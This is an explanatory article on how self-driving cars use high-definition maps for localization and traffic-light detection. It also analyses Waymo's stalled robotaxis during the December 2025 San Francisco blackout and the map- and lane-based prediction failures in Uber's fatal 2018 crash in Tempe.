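# How self-driving cars rely on pre-built maps of the road, and what happens when the map is wrong

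## What an HD map contains and which sensing it replaces

A high-definition (HD) map is a digital model of a road that a company builds in advance and an automated vehicle carries on board. It records the position of each lane, road edge, traffic light and sign to within centimetres or decimetres, along with the rules that apply there. An ordinary navigation map, or standard-definition (SD) map, has roads and turns but no lane-level geometry. That is enough for a human driver, who can see the road.

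The heaviest users of HD maps are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, drives them. NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a mature ADS as one that aims to do all of the driving, on a sustained basis and without a driver's involvement, within a defined set of conditions. To do this, the vehicle senses its surroundings live. Cameras detect colours and lettering, lidar builds a 3D picture by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed even in rain or fog. In principle, those sensors could find most of what the map holds. With the map, the vehicle doesn't have to find it again on every trip, but the map can be wrong.

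### What is in the map

HD maps have no agreed official definition. Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* that the industry expects HD maps to have an accuracy of 10 to 20 cm, but they know of no international document that sets this figure. Several file standards divide the contents differently, though the layers they include are largely the same.

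The bottom layer of an HD map is geometry, meaning lane boundaries and centre lines, kerbs, and the rise and fall of the road surface. The next layer records how lanes connect, for example that the left-hand lane before a junction feeds two particular lanes after it. The map also stores the position in space of each signal and sign. It attaches rules to all of these, such as speed limits or the hours when a reversible lane changes direction. Another layer is used for localization, which means working out the vehicle's exact position and heading. In NDS, one of the standards, this layer stores poles, walls, signs and traffic lights as landmarks.

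Some map entries match nothing on the street. San Francisco has Safety Zones where buses and streetcars load passengers, and unless signs say otherwise, a car may not pass a bus stopped near one at more than 10 mph. Waymo (2020), Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote that it was encoding these zones into its map as a base layer. Waymo also marks which roller shutters and dropped kerbs are real driveways, so that the software has a list of places where a car might pull out.

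The Automotive Edge Computing Consortium, an industry body, sorts road information by how fast it changes. The positions of vehicles and pedestrians change within seconds, fallen trees and illegally parked cars within minutes, roadworks and lane closures within hours, and lanes, signals and traffic rules over days or longer. The surveyed HD map mostly contains the slowest group. Roadworks are difficult to handle because, within hours, they rearrange lanes that the map records as permanent.

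### From survey to release

To map a new city, Waymo has staff drive sensor-equipped cars down each street, recording its shape with lidar. The company then turns the recordings into a map and labels the lane lines, signals and speed limits. It tests and verifies the map before sending it to the rest of the fleet.

Survey cars are expensive. According to Wijaya and colleagues, they usually carry lidar, cameras covering 360 degrees, radar, a corrected satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Few such cars exist and each has a lot of road to cover, so map updates are slow. Many researchers now prefer crowdsourcing, in which ordinary cars upload data from their own sensors. This updates the map far more often, but the data is worse because the sensors are cheaper and differ from car to car.

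Checking a map is hard because the only true reference is the road. A company can compare the map with a second, more precise survey, but it has to make that survey first. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check maps without one. The researchers generated lane-level maps of areas in four German cities from open government data, then ran automatic checks for impossible geometry, broken lane connections and elevation errors. When they planted defects of these kinds, the checks caught every one and raised no false alarms. But the checks only test a map against rules for what any road should look like, so a well-formed map of a street that the city repainted last week would pass even if it showed the old markings.

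After Waymo releases a map, its cars compare their sensor data with the map as they drive and upload the differences. Software handles most of these, and human mappers check some before the fleet gets the change.

### Finding the vehicle's place on the map

A car has to know where it is on the map before it can use the map for anything else. Without a map to match against, live sensing has to locate the car from GPS and painted lane lines. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), written at Ford, reports that GPS is accurate to between 1 and 5 m under an open sky, which is not enough to reliably tell which lane a car is in. Lane lines show where the car is between them, but almost nothing about how far along the road it is.

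Waymo describes its alternative as matching its maps with live sensor data, so that it need not rely solely on GPS. The general method goes like this:

1. A satellite receiver gives a rough position, which narrows the search to one stretch of the map.
2. The inertial unit and wheel sensors measure movement, and the software adds this up to carry the estimate forward from moment to moment.
3. Lidar or cameras pick up kerbs, poles, walls and lane lines. The software shifts and rotates this picture against the stored landmarks until the two line up.
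4. A filter blends the sources, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty, and puts out a position, a heading and an estimate of how wrong these might be.
5. The software looks up the lanes, signals and rules around that position and places them in the vehicle's own view of the road.

Blending these sources matters because each fails differently. Satellite signals drop out in tunnels and bounce off tall buildings, while inertial and wheel measurements are always available but accumulate error. If the satellite signal is lost and there is no other fixed reference, the position estimate typically drifts, then jumps back when the signal returns, as Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026) describe in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*. Matching landmarks to a map supplies that reference, provided the landmarks are still there.

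Reid's group at Ford used lane width to calculate how accurately a car must know its position. A US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and the widest ordinary passenger vehicle is 2.1 m, which leaves 0.75 m on each side. A curve reduces this by about 3 cm, to 0.72 m. An error in the car's estimated heading also misplaces its nose and tail, so the group set aside 0.15 m for heading errors of up to 1.5 degrees. That leaves 0.57 m for sideways position error. On a local street with 3 m lanes and tight bends, the total allowance is 0.33 m, and subtracting for a heading error of half a degree leaves 0.29 m after rounding.

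The true error may exceed these limits without warning only about once in a hundred million hours of driving. Everyday accuracy has to be much better. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve, which the paper notes they may not, the position must be within 0.20 m on freeways and 0.10 m on local streets 95% of the time. At 130 km/h, a car that updates its position ten times a second travels 3.6 m, a full lane's width, between updates, so the paper sets a minimum of 100 updates a second. All of these figures are design targets derived from the goal of making cars as safe as airliners, not legal standards or measurements of what any fleet achieves.

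Less demanding jobs need less. In a later paper about driver assistance, Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the sideways error that each question can tolerate, counting position, heading and map errors together:

| What the vehicle has to establish | Local road | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Which road it is on | 2.89 m | 3.57 m |
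| Which lane it is in | 1.38 m | 1.77 m |
| Where it is within the lane | 0.33 m | 0.72 m |

The effect of an error in the vehicle's estimated heading grows with distance. If the estimated position is 0.2 m too far to one side, the software misplaces a lane line 50 m ahead by 0.2 m. A heading error of 0.5 degrees shifts the same line sideways by 50 m × tan(0.5°), or about 0.44 m. The total error is about 0.64 m if both errors shift the line the same way, and about 0.24 m if they shift it in opposite directions.

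Both errors fall within the 95% targets for freeways, so a vehicle can meet its specification and still misplace a line 50 m ahead by most of the 0.72 m allowance. The combined error shrinks as the vehicle approaches, to 0.29 m at 10 m. But at 30 m/s the car covers 50 m in under two seconds, and it has to start steering before it gets there.

All of these figures describe the vehicle's position relative to the map, and the map has its own errors relative to the earth. If a whole district sits half a metre too far east in the map, a car that matches landmarks is hardly affected, because the mapped lanes are shifted by the same amount. A car that also uses satellite fixes gets two conflicting positions. If one lane line is wrong relative to everything around it, a car that follows that line will be in the wrong place on the road even if its localization is perfect.

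### The other jobs

Once the vehicle has a position, the map can fill in lanes that cameras cannot make out because the paint is worn or covered by traffic. Without the map, the vehicle would have to infer those lanes from kerbs, parked cars and the paths of vehicles ahead. But the map helps least where the paint is hardest to see, because lane paint is often one of the landmarks used for localization. Wijaya and colleagues warn that fading boundaries can spoil the match between sensors and map, and that the resulting position error could even cause accidents.

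The map also covers road that no sensor reaches, including the static surroundings more than 200 m away and around corners. He et al. give the example of a sharp bend just past the top of a hill, where the slope hides the curve from the forward cameras. A vehicle with the bend in its map can slow early, while one without it has to take every crest at a speed that allows for a bend it has not yet detected. Waymo gives the example of a junction where the cross street has a stop sign. The sign faces away from the robotaxi, but the map includes it, so the software can expect a crossing car to stop and react quickly if that car is coming too fast.

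An HD map stores the positions of traffic lights and the lanes they control, but the colour of a light always comes from live sensing. The stored position lets the software search only a small patch of the camera image. Without this data, the software has to search the whole scene, reject brake lights and shop signs, and decide which of several lights applies to its lane.

The map also marks the edges of the driveable surface. Cameras and lidar can easily detect a high kerb, but in an alley paved from wall to wall, a vehicle without the map would have to infer from their data which part is road.

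### The argument for carrying one

Waymo has made roughly the same argument for a decade. Waymo (2016) said a map meant its cars did not have to rely on GPS or on a single cue such as lane markings, and let their sensors and software focus more on moving objects. In 2020 it compared its system to a driver who has taken the same road hundreds of times and mostly needs to watch for what changes.

Waymo's current account, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), calls HD maps a powerful "prior", meaning an expectation that live sensing can confirm or overturn. The company treats the map as "another input—like our sensors, but acting as a mental memory". It says the map helps greatly in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and frees the onboard computer to handle anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map also gives Waymo a head start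 on validation in a new city, so riders get a driverless car from the first trip. AI keeps the map up to date.

The post has no figures for how much the map contributes. Waymo presents its two hundred million miles as the record of a system that includes maps, so they cannot show how the same cars would have done without them. Tesla, by contrast, has moved to driving without HD maps. Waymo's strongest argument is probably that maps supply information no onboard sensor could collect in time, like the hidden bend or the unsigned speed rule. Its argument that maps save computing seems more likely to weaken as technology improves, since some models can already draw a lane-level map from live sensors while driving.

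### Supplement or substitute

"Another input" describes a map that supplements sensing. The software weighs where the cameras detect the lane line against where the map places it. A map can also replace sensing, when the vehicle acts on a map entry without checking it. Waymo's point about computing is slightly at odds with the idea of a supplement, because if the map saves processing, the vehicle is doing less of some sensing than it otherwise would.

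One way to tell whether a map supplements a car's sensors or substitutes for them is to ask what the car would do if a map entry were false. The map is a supplement if the cameras would find the real lane line and the software would follow it. It is a substitute if the car would follow the map anyway, or would treat a missing entry as proof that nothing is there. A single map can be both. The Safety Zone rule is purely a substitute, because nothing on the street can be used to check it. A mapped lane line is a supplement on a dry afternoon but becomes a substitute when snow covers the paint, even if nobody decided that it should. Waymo says its cars recognize closures and construction zones missing from the map and adjust on the spot, which amounts to a claim that the map is only ever a supplement.

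### Ways for the map to be wrong

Some errors are introduced when the map is made. A surveying or labelling mistake may put a boundary half a metre off or assign a signal to the wrong lane. The map may also leave something out, even if every entry in it is correct. In 2024 Waymo recalled a map that lacked, near some poles, the hard road edge that its specification required between the pole and the driveable surface.

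A stale map was accurate when the company made it but no longer matches the road. Waymo's examples are a new crosswalk and an extra lane added to a wide street.

A vehicle can also match a correct map to the wrong position. Every lane, kerb and signal then shifts together, which can look much like a faulty map from inside the vehicle. A new survey fixes a map that is mistaken, incomplete or out of date, but not an error in the car's estimate of its heading.

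He and colleagues call HD maps safety-critical because localization, perception, prediction and motion planning all use them, and a defect can spread from one of these to the others. A misplaced lane boundary changes both where the vehicle steers and where the software predicts neighbouring cars will go. The steering and the predictions are then consistent with each other, but this isn't evidence that either is correct, because both rely on the same map entry.

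### Limits, remote help and recalls

One way companies can contain such errors is to restrict where and when the vehicle drives. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a company designs its ADS to drive. The Ford group suggested that the software could use the availability of good localization to test whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD, and that this availability might depend on where HD maps exist. An operator can also shrink the domain quickly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving that spring after its cars entered construction zones, and began to resume it on June 25, after it had started rolling out new software.

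Another is remote assistance, in which staff respond from a distance to a driverless vehicle's requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that these agents do not drive; they give advice, which the automated driving system (ADS) can reject. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, so nobody was watching each car. This limits what remote assistance can do about a bad map, because the software won't request help with a conflict between the map and the road that it hasn't detected.

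Remote agents can also give cars wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a survey of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Tesla is an exception to the advice-only rule because its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

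Finally, a defective map can lead to a recall, which for these vehicles seldom requires a garage visit. NHTSA (2016) takes the view that software is motor vehicle equipment, and its definition of software includes "data used to operate computers". Manufacturers must therefore report a safety defect in it as they would a faulty brake. Waymo's 2024 filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists both the driving software and the "5th Generation ADS map" as defective components in 672 vehicles. All of them were running the new software and map by June 6, four days before Waymo submitted the report.

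In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, Bryant Walker Smith (2024) distinguishes "physical" from "virtual" recalls. Under Smith's legal test, an update is a recall if it fixes an unreasonable safety risk, however easy the fix, but not if it improves something already reasonably safe. On that reasoning, adding a newly painted crosswalk to the map is ordinary upkeep unless leaving it out was dangerous. Smith expects disputes over which updates count as recalls to get worse as software does more of the driving.

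## Traffic lights located from the map, and the San Francisco blackout of 2025

A self-driving car uses its HD map to know where to look for a traffic light and a camera to read the light's colour, which neither lidar nor radar can detect. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, and a group at Stanford University each published a method like this in 2011, and developers still use the approach.

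The stored position matters because a traffic light is very small in a camera image. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 m/s², takes about 32 m to stop. The software needs to know the light's colour from well beyond that distance, when the whole signal housing may be only 14 pixels wide. It also has to pick the right signal. If a junction has a round light for cars going straight on and an arrow for cars turning left, a car that follows the wrong one can run a red light. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, addressed both problems at Google by giving each mapped signal a 3D position and a record of what it controls.

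The detector was tested on 1,383 camera frames from morning, afternoon and night. When it reported a light, it was right 99.65% of the time, but it found only about 62% of the lights present. Missing some lights to avoid false reports is a sensible trade-off, because a car gets many frames as it approaches a junction and can detect a light it missed earlier, while a single false green could put the car into cross traffic.

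*Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes Stanford's version. The car, a Volkswagen Passat called Junior, carried a list of signal locations. The software began looking for a signal at a distance that depended on the camera's resolution and the car's braking distance. It used the signal's stored location and the car's own position to work out where the signal should appear in the image. It then compared each spot in a small region around that point with a template of a traffic light and gave each spot a score.

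A single frame can be misleading, so the software kept a running grid of scores, called a histogram filter. It multiplied each new frame's scores into the grid, then blurred the grid to allow for uncertainty. A spot that looked like a traffic light in frame after frame built up a high score. The software took the highest-scoring spot as the signal and read the hue there as red, yellow or green, but it could not handle a signal that was dark.

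Junctions often have several signals for the same lane, and the Stanford group combined them, treating each as an independent measurement. If the odds start even and three independent readings each favour green by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 729 to 1. The real odds are probably lower, because low sun can wash out all three signals at once and an error in the car's heading shifts all three search regions the same way. Still, Junior used the method to drive through signalled junctions in real traffic, always with a safety driver behind the wheel. In a separate paper on traffic lights that year, the group reported accuracy of about 93% across noon, dusk and night.

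### How far off the projection can be

Simple geometry gives a signal's position in the camera image. An object *Z* metres ahead of the camera and *X* metres to one side of its axis appears *f* × *X* / *Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a signal housing 0.35 m wide and 50 m away appears 2,000 × 0.35 / 50 = 14 pixels wide.

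If the map has the signal 0.3 m too far to one side, the predicted point moves by 2,000 × 0.3 / 50 = 12 pixels. If the car's estimated heading is wrong by 0.5 degrees, the point moves by 2,000 × tan(0.5°), or about 17 pixels. The housing extends only 7 pixels either side of its centre, so either error alone puts the predicted point off the signal. If both errors are in the same direction, the predicted point is off by 29 pixels, about two housing widths.

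| Distance to the signal | Width of the housing | Shift from a 0.3 m map error | Shift from a 0.5° heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 7 px | 6 px | 17 px |
| 50 m | 14 px | 12 px | 17 px |
| 25 m | 28 px | 24 px | 17 px |

As the car approaches, the map error and the signal grow at the same rate in the camera image, so the error is always a little less than one housing width. The heading error stays at 17 pixels, which makes it the bigger problem at long range, when the car needs to decide whether to brake. Pitch causes the same problem vertically. If the car's nose dips by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the predicted position is off by more than the height of one lamp.

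The software therefore searches a region instead of reading the colour at the predicted point. To cover both errors in either direction, the region has to be 14 + 2 × 29 = 72 pixels wide and, with the same margin above and below, about 100 pixels tall. That is about 0.3% of a 2,040 × 1,080 image, the size Google used, so the map still removes nearly all of the search. But 72 pixels at 50 m covers 1.8 m of street, so a signal for the next lane that hangs within about a metre of the correct one will appear in the same region.

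### Signal detection since 2011

A natural improvement is to search a larger region when the map or the car's position is less certain. *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation* (Barnes, Maddern and Posner, 2015) did this in Oxford, using both uncertainties to calculate a region that should contain each light with 99.99% confidence. The region is small when the position estimate is good and grows to fill the image when it is very poor. The detector also favoured candidates close to the expected spot.

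In the best result, the map raised the share of detections that were real from about 57% to about 97%, at a setting that found 99% of the lights. It also cut computing time about tenfold. Positioning with an uncertainty of around 0.6 m worked nearly as well as far more precise methods, which was useful because the most precise equipment cost more than £100,000. The tests covered 102 lights, all in daylight.

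*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues, 2025) lists projection from the map as a method still commonly used to decide which light applies to the car. According to the paper, the method needs a detailed map and works less well when localization is off. Developers of Autoware, an open-source driving system, have run into the localization problem. A post on their forum, *Generalized Traffic Light Classification Architecture*, describes cropped images that contain only part of the light, or none of it, partly because the vehicle pitches, rolls and yaws.

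Maps have become very good at locating traffic lights. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a German dataset whose maps work directly in the self-driving software Autoware. They link every traffic light to the lanes it governs and place it accurately enough to line up with its pixels in a calibrated camera image. However, according to *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026), most detection methods report only individual lights or a general estimate of which ones matter, so other software must work out whether the car may go straight, left or right.

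Schmidt's group built an alternative that needs no map. Their software takes the colour that most of the detected lights show or, if there is no clear majority, gives priority to red, then yellow, then green. This method fails when a turning car has a red light but three green lights for traffic going straight make up the majority. To smooth out errors over time, the software weights the current frame and the two before it 3, 2 and 1, multiplies each weight by 3 for red, 2 for green or 1 for yellow, and picks the colour with the highest total. One green frame after two reds scores 6 against 9, so the result stays red. One red frame after two greens scores 9 against 6, so the result changes to red at once.

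The group tested this in a simulator, where adding traffic light recognition alone raised one AI driver's score by 14%. The detector has a category for lights that are off, but the scoring over three frames does not, and the software sends the AI driver no message when it has no colour to report. A dead traffic light could therefore look the same to the AI driver as no traffic light.

### When the map and the camera disagree

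Sometimes the camera doesn't detect a traffic light where the map shows one. A lorry may be blocking the view, the sun may be behind the signal, or the software may be searching the wrong part of the image because it has the car's position wrong. The safe default is to treat the unseen signal as red and slow down early enough to stop at the line, while searching a larger part of the image. This can cause needless braking, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision. If the city has permanently removed the signal, every car in the fleet will slow down there until the company corrects the map.

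A signal that is on the street but missing from the map is more dangerous. Crews put up temporary lights at roadworks, and cities install new ones. Software that searches only where the map places a light will miss the new one without detecting the mismatch, and the car may drive through a red. To prevent this, a second detector can search the whole image, and the car can obey any light that could plausibly apply to its lane. This uses up much of the computing that the map saved, and the car will sometimes stop for lights meant for trams, cyclists or another road.

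Moving a signal can cause either of these problems, but a small change may be harder to catch. Suppose a city replaces the round light over the left lane with an arrow and moves the round light one lane to the right. The search region still contains a light, and the camera reads its colour correctly, but the map assigns that colour to the wrong lane. The car would catch some of these errors by comparing the signal's shape with the type stored in the map. If they differ, the cautious response is to distrust the lane assignment and obey the most restrictive light in view, although the car will then sometimes stay stopped when its own light is green.

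Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. The map helps because an unlit signal is hard to see at night, and a car without a map might take the junction for one that never had lights. But a dark signal is easy to confuse with one that the camera has failed to see, because the car detects no colour in either case. Stopping and then proceeding is correct at a dark signal, but if the signal is actually red and the cross street has a green, the car pulls out in front of traffic that has no reason to stop. A cautious car therefore has to take time to confirm that the signal is dark.

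### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of those served there by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic signals went dark along major streets, and police had to direct traffic. Videos showed Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights flashing, some of them in the middle.

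The map was correct. The signals stood where Waymo had mapped them and governed the lanes it had recorded, but they had no power. The cars also had a suitable rule for dark signals. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, that its cars treat them as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday. The weak point was the process by which a car occasionally asks remote staff to confirm what it should do before it crosses. With so many signals out at once, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the backlog kept cars waiting on streets that were already jammed.

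During the peak of the outage, Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, and one car could have made several. The agency also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, at least two of them by first responders.

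According to SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before they reached a Waymo representative. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, nearly five hours after the outage began, and told its cars to pull over and return to their depots in waves. Rides resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

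### Why the cars asked for help

Asking for confirmation makes sense on an ordinary day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mapped signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software mistakes a lit signal for a dark one once in every 1,000 looks. Out of 10,000 signals, it will report about 11 as dark, and only one of them will be, so acting on a report without checking would be reckless. Now suppose that nine signals in ten have lost power. With the same error rate, the software will report about 9,001 signals as dark, and 9,000 of them will be. The check is now almost never needed, but a car without information about the blackout will still ask for it.

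The checks also depend on Waymo's remote agents, who are few compared with its cars. As an illustration, if ten agents each settle a request in 30 seconds, they clear 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an agent. Even a modest overload can therefore leave cars that would have paused briefly waiting long enough to block a street.

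Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, that they might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account fits the last of these best, but communication problems may also have contributed, since the blackout knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

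Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free particular cars in a particular order to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith's larger objection is to how the cars behave while they wait. A level 4 system on the standard scale of driving automation must be able to bring itself to a safe state without human help, whereas a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. Smith argues that level 3 might be the better label if Waymo's cars pause in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

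### Criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Koopman told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. In Koopman's view, the company should have suspended service as soon as cars began to have trouble. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

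The point about timing is persuasive. According to *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout*, a caller complained to the city about a robotaxi stuck at a dark traffic light 15 minutes after the Fire Department was called to the substation, and Waymo kept offering rides for hours after that. The distinction between operations and software is less convincing, because the requests that overwhelmed the staff came from a rule in the cars' software. Waymo says it set that rule "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and had not yet adapted it to the size of its fleet. More agents would have shortened the queue, but so would a rule that triggered fewer requests.

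Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Matthew Wansley of the Cardozo School of Law pointed to a paper he had co-written two months earlier, which proposed that regulators require these companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected by the outage. Those cars had human drivers on board, so their performance is weak evidence of how driverless Teslas would have coped.

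Waymo first stressed the scale of the outage and its cooperation with the city. At a conference held by state regulators in January 2026, its representative Jack Stoddard conceded that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Stoddard declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline. At a city hearing on March 2, Waymo apologized but still would not disclose how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote operator.

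The main technical change is that Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional outage. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said that cars facing dark lights in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This addresses the right problem, because the cars had lacked that information. Waymo also said it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank problems by urgency.

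However, an outage notice can become outdated, just as a map can, because power usually returns street by street. If a car still expects dark signals after the lights come back on, it may mistake a red light it cannot see for a dead one, stop briefly, and then pull out into traffic that has a green. Neither Waymo, in its post, nor Jain, at the hearing, explained how quickly a car learns that power has returned to a street.

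## The crosswalk assumption in Uber's fatal 2018 test drive

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Investigators reported no error in the car's map. Uber's software used lanes and crosswalks to predict where other road users would go, and Herzberg was crossing at a point with no crosswalk.

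The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system (ADS) still under development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame.

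### How the software predicted paths

The car could drive itself only on routes that Uber had already mapped. The mapped route served as its starting plan, which the software adjusted when something seemed likely to get in the way. To judge that, it followed these steps:

1. It detected an object and classified it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal, based on its class and location. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane.
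3. It generated possible paths from the goal and from the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions.
4. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's plan.

The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". It treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could still project their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

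The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed, then treated the object as if it had just appeared, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation.

The crosswalk positions almost certainly came from the map, though neither document states this outright. The map included road markings, and when the car first detected Herzberg, the nearest crosswalk was about 220 m ahead, roughly twice the range the NTSB gives for the lidar.

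### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. Herzberg was walking from the central reservation on the car's left towards the right-hand kerb. When the radar first detected her, she was about 107 m ahead, in the middle of two left-turn lanes that were beginning to form.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
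| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

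At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right, which was the way she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency for the first time. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

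The pedestrian's movement alone would have been enough to predict the collision. Judging by the road's dimensions, she covered about 3 m between first detection and the edge of the left through lane, which she reached 3.9 seconds before impact, so she was moving at about 1.8 m/s. At that speed she would cross the 4.1 m lane in about 2.4 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded her there.

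The car also had room to stop. Uber let the software increase braking by 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². From 20 m/s (45 mph), the car would travel about 26 m while the braking built up and another 16 m before stopping, for a total of 42 m. It was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. It could have stopped in time if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact.

But the software discarded its record of Herzberg's movement each time it changed its classification of her. When it first predicted that she would travel along the left lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, it had held the same classification for only 0.3 seconds. At her walking speed, she moved about half a metre sideways in that time. That is little evidence against the goal of following the lane, especially when the sensors are measuring a person and a bicycle together. Until 2.7 seconds before impact,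 the software returned to this prediction whenever the classification held. At 2.5 seconds, with her classified as a bicycle, it made the same prediction and kept it for about a second, although she would have moved nearly 2 m sideways by the end of that time.

### What the missing crosswalk did

Press coverage at the time oversimplified the crosswalk's role. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted an NTSB document to the effect that the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. A similar passage in the NTSB's final report attributes the failure to classify Herzberg to the lack of a crosswalk.

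However, according to the analysis in the same report, the software could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of jaywalking. This fits better with the rest of the description, since the software had to classify someone in the middle of a block as a pedestrian before it could project a pedestrian's path for them. On this reading, the missing crosswalk explains why a pedestrian would have had no goal, but not why the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle and then a bicycle. The bicycle she was pushing may have contributed to these errors.

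The lanes probably contributed more directly to the software's error. Between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the pedestrian's goal was to travel along the lane. The map placed the lane correctly, and most vehicles and bicycles in it do travel along it, but the software gave the road layout too much weight in predicting what one particular object would do.

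Live sensing should be able to override an assumption drawn from the map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 objects in this lane is crossing it, the rest are travelling along it, and a second of steady sideways movement is 500 times as likely from an object that is crossing. After a second of such movement, the odds are 500 to 99, or about 5 to 1, that the object is crossing. But if crossing is not among the possible goals, its starting probability is zero, and no amount of sideways movement can raise it. Uber's software was not quite this rigid, because it could predict a pedestrian's path from movement while the classification stayed the same. However, it discarded an object's movement history whenever the classification changed, and with it the evidence that could have corrected the assumed goal.

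Uber had reason to know that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers while testing. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes how the company trained operators for this.

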